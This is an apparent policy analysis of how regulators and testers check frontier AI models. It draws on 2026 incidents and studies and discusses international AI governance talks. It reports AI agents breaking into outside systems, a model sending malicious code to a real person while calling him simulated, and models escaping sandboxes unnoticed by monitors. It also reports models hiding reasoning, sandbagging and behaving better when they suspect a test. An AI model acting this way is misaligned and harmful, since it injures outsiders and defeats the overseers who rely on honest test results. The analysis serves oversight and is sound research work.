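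Two insiders told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, and four said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. In its public statement, the company mentioned none of this and didn't say when it had learned of the incident. The employees may have gone to the press because they thought it would act faster than a regulator. Many of them probably also work in California, where a European promise of protection is of limited use against an American employer.

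Outside researchers found the wiki activity without access to OpenAI's systems. They searched the public internet for signs of AI agents, such as edits at superhuman speed and accounts with names like "OpenAIResearcher". Within hours of the Reuters story, others had joined the search, including a German researcher who gave his own AI agent the published data and told it to look for similar traces elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that a volunteer group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the German site.

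The volunteers' findings warrant some caution because most consist of a handful of posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers can't tell which company ran most of the agents. They can also see only what agents leave in public, so they would have had little chance of finding Anthropic's three incidents. Mythos 5's malicious package was public for only about an hour, and Anthropic learned of all three incidents only from its own test records.

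Researchers can see more when a developer invites them in. OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine the Hugging Face break-in. According to Techzine, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through the unauthorised message system and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's July posts had described "a combination" of models without giving either number. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, and the reviewers got a few days on site and looked at roughly one week of events. They therefore didn't cover a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week.

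Victims can provide useful evidence when an attack is easy to notice. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. This gave the public a second account to compare with OpenAI's. The wiki's moderator saw the agents' posts three months before the story broke but had no reason to suspect anything more than spam. Lawsuits may reveal more. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and a court could order the company to hand over records, though OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

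The Scientific Panel told Virkkunen in October that it feared many incidents were going unreported. The AI Office could easily look into this by asking every developer of a systemic-risk model to search its logs for visits to the 14 sites on the volunteers' list. That would show whose agents had visited them. The office has not said whether it has done so.

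## Checking whether filings and test results are true

Anthropic's July account of its three break-ins was incomplete. The company had used an AI agent to pick out the test runs that might have had internet access, and the agent missed a batch. Staff came across the batch in August while gathering records to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The missed runs included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

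There is no sign that anyone hid the fourth break-in. The threat of a fine for false answers does little about mistakes that a company doesn't know it has made. This mistake came to light because an outsider was about to read the raw records. A regulator that receives only a summary can't apply the same pressure.

### Filings that are accurate but misleading

A company can also mislead a regulator with figures that are all correct. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it decided the model had not reached the higher of its two risk thresholds for biology. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to do the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic didn't make clear what result would have crossed the threshold. This estimate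 could therefore nearly double again with the next model, and Anthropic could still reach the same conclusion.

Before a developer's next model is ready, the AI Office could ask which test score would change the company's mind. It has good grounds to ask because the Code of Practice requires developers to define their risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities. Committing to a score in advance would leave the developer much less room to reinterpret the result later.

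A regulator also depends on tests that the developer designed. The Norwegian research institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results in the card relied on internal test software, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. An outsider who gets a lower score therefore can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or just spent more on the test. Simula notes that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how it compared models.

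Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how one doubtful test can weaken a broader safety claim. The company claims that its models are very unlikely to have undetected misalignment (aims or habits that its developers didn't intend) that is severe and pervasive. One of the four supporting claims rests on its own alignment tests. Under limitations, the company concedes that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would make that support weaker than it looks. Because the report numbers its claims, a regulator can at least find the tests in question and ask for their raw results.

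Models now help with the checking too. *Evaluation Awareness*, a brief from the US think tank IAPS, points out that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software that developers used to evaluate them. IAPS worries that a misaligned model could sabotage those tools. Government testers have a version of the same problem, because AISI used Opus 5 to run simulated scenarios that tested models including Opus 5 itself.

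### Short tests and changed versions

Hands-on tests can mislead for more ordinary reasons, and the simplest is lack of time. In July, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release (Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026)). According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A tester with a few days can't do those experiments, so it can report only a weak result or none.

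The model a tester studies may differ from the one customers use. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed considerably between two versions with the same name. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes a different problem for outside testers. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a prompt in Anthropic's coding tool, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Testers using the ordinary programming interface got a refusal unless they chose to send flagged prompts on to Opus 4.8.

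Suppose a test has 100 tasks, the safeguards flag 20 of them, and Fable 5 solves 72 of the other 80. A tester who leaves out the flagged tasks reports 90%. A tester who counts refusals as failures reports 72%, and one who sends the flagged tasks to Opus 4.8 might report 84%. All three would call the result Fable 5's score. CAISI and AISI can avoid this ambiguity when developers give them versions with these safeguards off, but their results don't describe what a customer can do.

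Testers may also fail to draw out an ability that the model has. The Code requires signatories to use methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming (sandbagging), and to leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed (Apollo Research, 2026). No reliable method for catching sandbagging exists yet. In December 2025 UK AISI reported on a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them with ten detection methods. The second team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the others.

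### The 96% figure

On 2 December 2026, UK AISI published new evidence that models are becoming harder to check, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Monitors are usually AI models that read another model's actions or written reasoning and flag anything that looks wrong. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), tracks several properties that monitors depend on. AISI had predicted in May that these properties would weaken, and some weakened faster than it expected.

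One such property is that models write down their reasoning when a problem is hard. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only six-minute problems this way. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

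In another experiment, AISI asked models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. Earlier models had stayed below 15%. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure is a better guide to what an attacker could do with a version that doesn't refuse. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

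In a separate pre-release test of Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI made a similar count for Mythos 5 in an October study, searching the model's private reasoning for any passage that considered or stated this, and found one in 2% of runs. The two counts may come from different scenarios, so they are only roughly comparable.

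A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a model that does believe it may behave the same anyway. The 96% figure also doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test during real work. If it does so in 90% of ordinary jobs, its suspicion barely distinguishes tests from real work, and a model that behaved well whenever it was suspicious would behave well most of the time. If it does so in only 1%, it could behave well in almost every test and differently for almost every customer.

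Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness affected a choice in 43% of the audit records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A model might have become more careful, or acted recklessly because it thought nothing was real.

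Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by running the same task twice and changing only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then repeated it with an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But it is the most direct public evidence that a recent model behaves better when it knows it is in a test.

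Open models have this problem too. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models' evaluation awareness had risen within months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

### Better behaviour or better recognition

After Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source project during AISI's tests, the October study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether other models would do the same. The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target, and began each run with a summary of earlier failed attempts. They then measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

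| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved much better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. AISI says it can't tell. The better-behaved models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, and AISI's reading of Opus 5.5's reasoning suggested that this suspicion might account for part of the improvement.

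There is some evidence for better training. Ticong reported in September that Anthropic, in its own simulations, found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Both organisations therefore saw a large improvement, but Anthropic's figure for the remaining risk is about a hundred times AISI's 0.3%. The two tests counted different things, so both figures could be right. A regulator with only one of them would still have a very incomplete picture of the model.

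A score of zero can also have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, such as trouble setting up an account, so a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse in a test than in real life, just as a model that suspects an alignment test may behave better. AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while maintaining that the person was simulated.

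Asking a model questions cannot replace testing its behavior. In replays of the original incident, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real human unconnected to the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. Even when they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

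Mythos 5 tended to find bad reasons to believe its target was fake, and those reasons made an attack look harmless to anyone who read its reasoning. According to AISI, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident for this reason. A company could therefore truthfully state in a filing to the AI Office that its monitoring had found nothing, even after such an incident.

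Settling the dispute about newer models would require knowing how Anthropic changed its training after Mythos 5. AISI lists its lack of such information among the study's limitations. The AI Office can demand this information under Article 91, at least for models on the EU market, but it is not publicly known to have run a comparable test.

### Testers who need an invitation

AISI can test a closed model only if the developer agrees, so it has a reason to be polite to developers. Its report on the July incident suggests that it will still publish unfavourable findings. AISI wrote that the agents had shown "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" of a severity it hadn't expected. It also advised readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", The Record reports, and that advice could look like a favour to Anthropic.

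The evidence on what UK AISI may publish is mixed. Its December findings include a model code-named DERWENT, which escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. AISI has not named the developer. If the model was still unreleased, anonymity could be a fair condition of early access, but customers and other governments can't act on a warning about a model they can't identify. In an earlier report, AISI drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years and published the results mainly as trends, which also protects individual developers.

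Some findings reach the public through the developer. Anthropic included AISI's results in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and again for Mythos 5.2. System cards reach a wide audience, but the developer decides where the results appear and what surrounds them. For the October study, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete records and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI based all its results on the complete records. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day, and AISI was also giving METR the records for an independent review. These are good terms for checking a finding, but they applied to an incident that was already public, and AISI may get less freedom in a routine test before a launch.

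CAISI's independence problem is political as well as commercial, since officials reportedly told it to stop publishing findings on frontier models. An evaluator appointed by the Commission under Article 92 would not need a developer's invitation, but it is unclear whether the Commission would publish an embarrassing result in full.

Defenders of the voluntary system reply that publication matters less than whether the product improves. A tester who promises discretion may hear about weaknesses sooner, and a developer can fix them before attackers read about them. Anthropic changed its defences after the joint work in 2025, which supports this argument. It also responded to the incidents of July 2026 by setting out its plans on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In the system card for Mythos 5.1, it cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk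 of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

That second set of changes is weaker evidence for keeping findings private, because it came after AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made the matter public. Private findings probably improve products, but outsiders have to take the tester's word that the problem existed and the developer's word that it was fixed.

### Three inspections in other fields

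Other regulators have measured what happens when someone checks a company's reports.

#### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state regulator. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

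Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the repeat checks and the pay.

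Under the Code of Practice, developers choose their own external evaluators, much as plants chose their auditors under Gujarat's old system. The Commission could copy Gujarat's reform by assigning evaluators at random from an approved list and paying them from a fee on all developers. But a second team in Gujarat could repeat a measurement at the same chimney with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit, whereas two good evaluators can honestly disagree about a model's alignment. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors. There are only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would often send the same people back to the same company.

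#### Bank inspections in Italy

Banks regularly report to their supervisors how many of their loans have gone bad, and a weak bank has a motive to count a failing loan as healthy. Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021), in *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision*, studied what changed when the Bank of Italy sent inspectors to read the files on site. Supervisors normally inspect the banks that worry them most, which would distort a simple comparison. The researchers used a nearly random part of the selection process to compare inspected banks with similar uninspected ones.

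Inspected banks later reclassified more loans as bad, which suggests that their earlier reports had been too favourable. They also lent less for a while, cutting loans to weak borrowers. The Bank of Italy already had the power to demand reports, so the study measures what inspection adds to compelled disclosure.

Bank inspection is the closest parallel to the embedded evaluators that the AI Office is considering. An inspector working inside a developer could compare a Model Report with the test logs behind it. But a bank's inspector can look up whether a borrower has missed payments and apply a settled definition of a bad loan, whereas no file at an AI company records whether a model is safe. The AI inspector would find only more tests with the same weaknesses. A central bank can also compare many similar banks and has long experience of what their files should look like.

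#### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's cars detected when they were being tested and behaved differently. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their exhaust on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens had met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, was generally at or below the limit.

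In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen a notice describing how the company had cheated on emissions tests. Software in the cars used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect an official test, and ran the full pollution controls only then. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. For over a year, Volkswagen had blamed technical faults. It admitted the truth after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

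Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and the people responsible. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, in which case there is no such code to find and perhaps nobody to blame. It is also harder to do the equivalent of road testing for a model. Anyone can drive a car on a public road, but a model's real use is customers' private work, and usually only the developer has the records.

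### A claim, a test and a follow-up question

Regulators caught Volkswagen because a measurement didn't match a filing and they kept asking why. The AI Office could likewise compare measurements of Mythos 5 with Anthropic's confidential Model Report and investigate any mismatch. In its public system card, Anthropic described the model as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour, and as more aligned than other developers' models. It also admitted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. The Model Report may make the same claims.

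AISI's 100 scenarios test one part of them. Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8 and 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap is too big to be luck, because even if AISI had run each scenario only once, the 95% ranges would be 50% to 69% for Mythos 5 and 4% to 15% for Opus 4.8.

The claims could still be true despite the mismatch. AISI modelled its scenarios on something Mythos 5 had already done, so they probably show that model at its worst. Some of Opus 4.8's runs ended early because it ran out of room for text. Anthropic's claims presumably averaged over many kinds of behaviour, most of them unrelated to hacking.

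It does justify questioning Anthropic, which the AI Office can do under Article 91 because Fable 5, the same underlying model, is on sale in the EU. The office could ask for every test behind the two comparisons, with the versions compared, the number of runs and each model's results. It could then ask how often each model had acted against people or systems outside its task during long, unsupervised tasks, and how often it had suspected it was being tested.

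| Anthropic's answer | What it would suggest | What the AI Office could do next |
|---|---|---|
| It ran no long tasks in which the model could reach outsiders | The claims were broader than the evidence | Ask for a corrected report and a new test |
| It ran such tasks, and Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 | The report left out a relevant result | Ask who knew and why they left it out, and consider formal proceedings |
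| It ran such tasks, and Mythos 5 did as well as Opus 4.8 | The two tests differ, or the model recognised one of them | Demand access under Article 92 and run both tests side by side |

The third answer would take the most work. Testers would start with Anthropic's scenarios and change one feature at a time to match AISI's, beginning with the summary of failed attempts, until the gap appeared. They would also run each version with and without a line telling the model it was being tested. If that line alone removed most of the attacks, the AI Office would have good reason to distrust every reassuring behavioural result in the Model Report and to ask for evidence from real use instead.

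## Using the knowledge in international talks on AI risk

Once a government has checked what it knows about a frontier model, it can act on that knowledge at home or take it to other governments. The effect abroad depends largely on how much weight other governments give its views.

The evidence on standing is thinner than the evidence on what regulators know. AISI publishes how often a model succeeded in ten attempts, but foreign ministries rarely explain why they invited one country and left out another. Outsiders can at least observe five signs:

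- which bodies other governments invite to talks;
- whose measurements and rules others cite or copy;
- who leads joint work;
- who gets early access to models;
- whose questions developers and rival governments answer.

All five signs can mislead. A host may invite a body out of courtesy, and a network may give the lead to whichever member volunteers for the administrative work. The signs are better evidence when they involve someone giving something up, such as a government conceding a point in a negotiation because of another country's finding. The public record of 2025 and 2026 contains little evidence of this kind.

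### The case for testers

A supporter of AISI could argue for its standing like this:

1. A body that tests frontier models has first-hand findings about them.
2. Other governments need such findings and can't easily produce their own.
3. Governments listen to a body that has something they need.

The developer decides which version of a model to share, for how long and with which safeguards switched off, so the findings may be less first-hand than they look. The results therefore need careful reading, but this is a weak reason to ignore them. Although Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview, AISI itself measured what the model could do on AISI's simulated networks.

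It is more doubtful that other governments need AISI for this. Once AISI publishes a result, officials in Japan or Brazil can read it for free, and Anthropic reprints some of AISI's results in its system cards. If AISI keeps a result private, other governments can't cite it and may not know it exists. But they do have to work with AISI's staff to benefit from their experience, because the staff know which tests tend to break and which versions of a model to ask for.

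Even a government that needs the findings may not let the tester influence its policy. Technical advice helps officials pursue the goals they already have, but it has much less effect on which goals they choose, especially on trade or military advantage.

### The case for a regulator with a large market

The argument for the AI Office starts from money:

1. Frontier developers want to sell in the EU, which has about 450 million people.
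2. To sell there, they must answer the AI Office, wherever they have their headquarters.
3. Other governments have to deal with a regulator that their own companies must answer.

A developer that wants European customers can still withhold its most dangerous model from them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The AI Office then has the least power over the models that other governments most want to discuss. This matters less when the developer also sells a general version of the same model in Europe, as Anthropic does with its Fable models.

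Companies with a duty to answer may still not give useful answers, and the duty is hard to enforce against a company with no staff or sales in Europe. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer. If the AI Office can't get full answers from Chinese companies, it will have little to contribute to a discussion of Chinese models.

The last step is the weakest, because a foreign government can engage with a regulator by pressing it to do less. CAISI's mandate includes opposing foreign regulation. American officials give the AI Office plenty of attention, but that doesn't mean they give weight to its judgement of a model.

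### A network led by testers

The best evidence for hands-on testing comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted the current name and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

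The new name describes a narrower job. The members work on how to test models and leave governments to decide what to do about the results. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and include estimates of uncertainty. They also agreed that evaluators should check how models perform in different languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

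The members didn't agree on which measurements matter most when time is short, or on how much evaluators should tell each other. They also left open whether every test should start from a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm. These questions are closer to policy, because when a government chooses what to measure, it also partly decides which risks to worry about.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guide tells evaluators outside government how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep records and fix bugs. Britain coordinated the work, but the guide builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, so NIST, CAISI's parent body, also shaped the content.

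Members also published papers on three of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, Canada's about what evaluators should share, and France's about what to do first with a small budget. AISI lists no such paper from the European Commission. This suggests that the countries with testing institutes do most of the network's intellectual work.

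The EU's seat is weaker evidence for either argument. The EU joined in 2024, before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so it can't have gained its seat by enforcing them.

The guide could have more influence in Europe than the EU's share of the work suggests. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and the Code of Practice requires most signatories to bring in outside evaluators. If the AI Office treated the network's guide as a description of the state of the art, methods that AISI helped to write would reach companies that AISI can't compel. The two routes would then complement each other, with testers supplying the methods and the regulator making companies use them. There is no public sign yet that the AI Office has treated the guide this way.

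### Joint tests

The network's joint exercises show a similar division of labour. For the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone could download that model, so they didn't need Meta's permission or have to keep the results secret.

By July 2025 the members were testing AI agents. AISI led the work on cybersecurity, and Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The European Commission took part but led neither. The members wanted to learn how to run such tests in different countries and languages, and warned against using the results to judge the models.

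Singapore has led more joint testing than the EU, despite having a small home market and no leading frontier developer. This is hard to explain by market size, but it fits the argument that technical skill earns a role in joint testing.

The more sensitive tests happen in smaller groups. AISI and CAISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and in 2025 both received details of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards. The AI Office took part in neither arrangement. In a joint assessment of a rival country's model, each side must trust the other's methods and share the blame if the result is wrong, so taking part is a stronger sign of standing than belonging to a ten-member network.

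However, AISI's partnership with CAISI didn't prevent the White House hold in September. The American testers apparently valued their British colleagues, but officials elsewhere in the government still put AISI at the back of the queue.

### Summits

Britain has a strong position at AI summits, but it is hard to tell how much of it comes from testing. In November 2023 it hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China. It launched its testing body, AISI, the same year. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI provides the report's secretariat. Britain could have gained this role by testing models or by hosting the first summit, and the two happened too close together to separate their effects.

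The Paris summit of February 2025 is a better test, because governments there had to agree on a text. Britain wanted the declaration to deal more seriously with national security and the practical side of global governance. It had the most experienced government testers in the world, but their technical knowledge wasn't enough to change the text, and Britain refused to sign. The United States also refused, while the EU and China signed.

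In his speech in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European rules for technology companies and warned governments against tightening them. This supports the claim that other governments must deal with a regulator whose rules bind their companies. But Vance was trying to weaken the rules, and showed no interest in what the regulator might learn through them.

The meetings of 2026 dealt less with testing frontier models. At the G7 summit, France and its guests discussed supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of incident reports, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The AI Office, unlike AISI, receives such reports, but it may not be able to pass them on.

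In July all members of the United Nations met in Geneva for their first dedicated dialogue on AI governance. Roberto Viola spoke for the EU and its member states (European Union, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). He runs the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the people who enforce the AI Act could brief him directly. But the meeting was open to every country, so taking part is little evidence of a country's standing. The co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, which have no frontier developers.

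Britain will have a better opportunity in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to use it to pursue common international safety standards. The presidency lets Britain set the agenda, but the other members, including the United States, would still have to agree to any standards.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, began talking directly about AI risk. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at their May summit in Beijing, the two delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue,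 according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

The first US-China session on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade talks. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives the commerce ministry's account. Days later, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, compares the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

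No EU or UK body is publicly known to have taken part in these contacts. The US and Chinese governments both describe the dialogue as being between the two of them, and Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) calls it "formal bilateral". AISI's test results did not get Britain a place in the talks, nor did the size of its market get the EU one.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC in May that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI. This is one side's flattering view of itself, but it suggests that a country also gains standing from having the companies that build the models, which both arguments leave out. Two governments that fear each other's models have a reason to talk, regardless of what a third country has measured or made illegal.

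Even CAISI, the U.S. government's own tester, has no publicly confirmed role in these talks. Bessent led the American side, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said who will staff the incident channel.

#### Britain's own talks with China

Britain and China hold a separate AI dialogue, which met in Beijing on 20 May. According to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), Chris Jones, a director at the British Foreign Office, and Sun Xiaobo, who heads the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, chaired the meeting. Officials from several other departments attended, including the British science department, which AISI was then part of, but MLex doesn't list AISI itself.

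The two sides agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance. China may have taken the meeting more seriously because Britain has a testing institute, but nothing in the published account suggests this. According to that account, the meeting was between two governments, and diplomats led the British side.

#### What outsiders could contribute

Testing could still become important in the talks between the United States and China. Bessent expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release, although China's public summary didn't mention them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds. That argument supports having testers, but mostly American and Chinese ones. Beijing has little reason to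 rely on a British institute that works so closely with CAISI.

The talks may also stay too modest to need much testing. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants an agreement that puts some limits on both countries' AI. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on subjects such as cyberattacks and biosecurity. Brookings thinks both are more than anyone can reasonably expect from the next phase. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, described a smaller first step, in which the governments would exchange limited technical information without revealing anything sensitive.

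The most obvious gap is that neither government has explained what counts as an incident for the incident channel. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In June 2026, during an internal exercise at OpenAI, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an American ally and could accept that explanation. If the model had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would have had to decide within hours whether the intrusion was an accident or an intelligence operation, and there is no public evidence that anyone would have called them.

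Both European routes have produced something negotiators could use on this problem. The EU's Code of Practice already sorts serious incidents into categories with reporting deadlines, which could serve as a first draft. The deadlines would need to be shorter, since waiting five days for a report on a cybersecurity breach is reasonable for a regulator but far too long for a government that thinks it is under attack. AISI learned from its own accident in July that agents can attack strangers without being told to, and it has records of what such an attack looks like. There is no public sign that Washington or Beijing has asked for the EU's categories or AISI's records.

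According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, European leaders worry that the United States could change any part of its policy in a deal with China, and EU members have no common position on China. The AI Office can enforce the AI Act without a common position, but it can't offer China or the United States much on the EU's behalf if member states disagree about what they want.

### What each body may tell others

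A finding is of little use in a negotiation if the body that has it must keep it secret. The AI Office, AISI and CAISI all face limits on what they can disclose, and these limits have different sources.

| Body | Main limit on sharing | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the AI Act | EU lawmakers; the article also contains exceptions |
| AISI | Terms agreed with each developer | The developer |
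| CAISI | Developers' terms, classification and instructions from the administration | The developer or the US government, depending on the limit |

#### The AI Office

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, including outside experts, to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and national security. The duty covers what developers file under Articles 53 and 55. An official who has read a Model Report therefore can't informally pass it to a foreign colleague, even if it would be useful.

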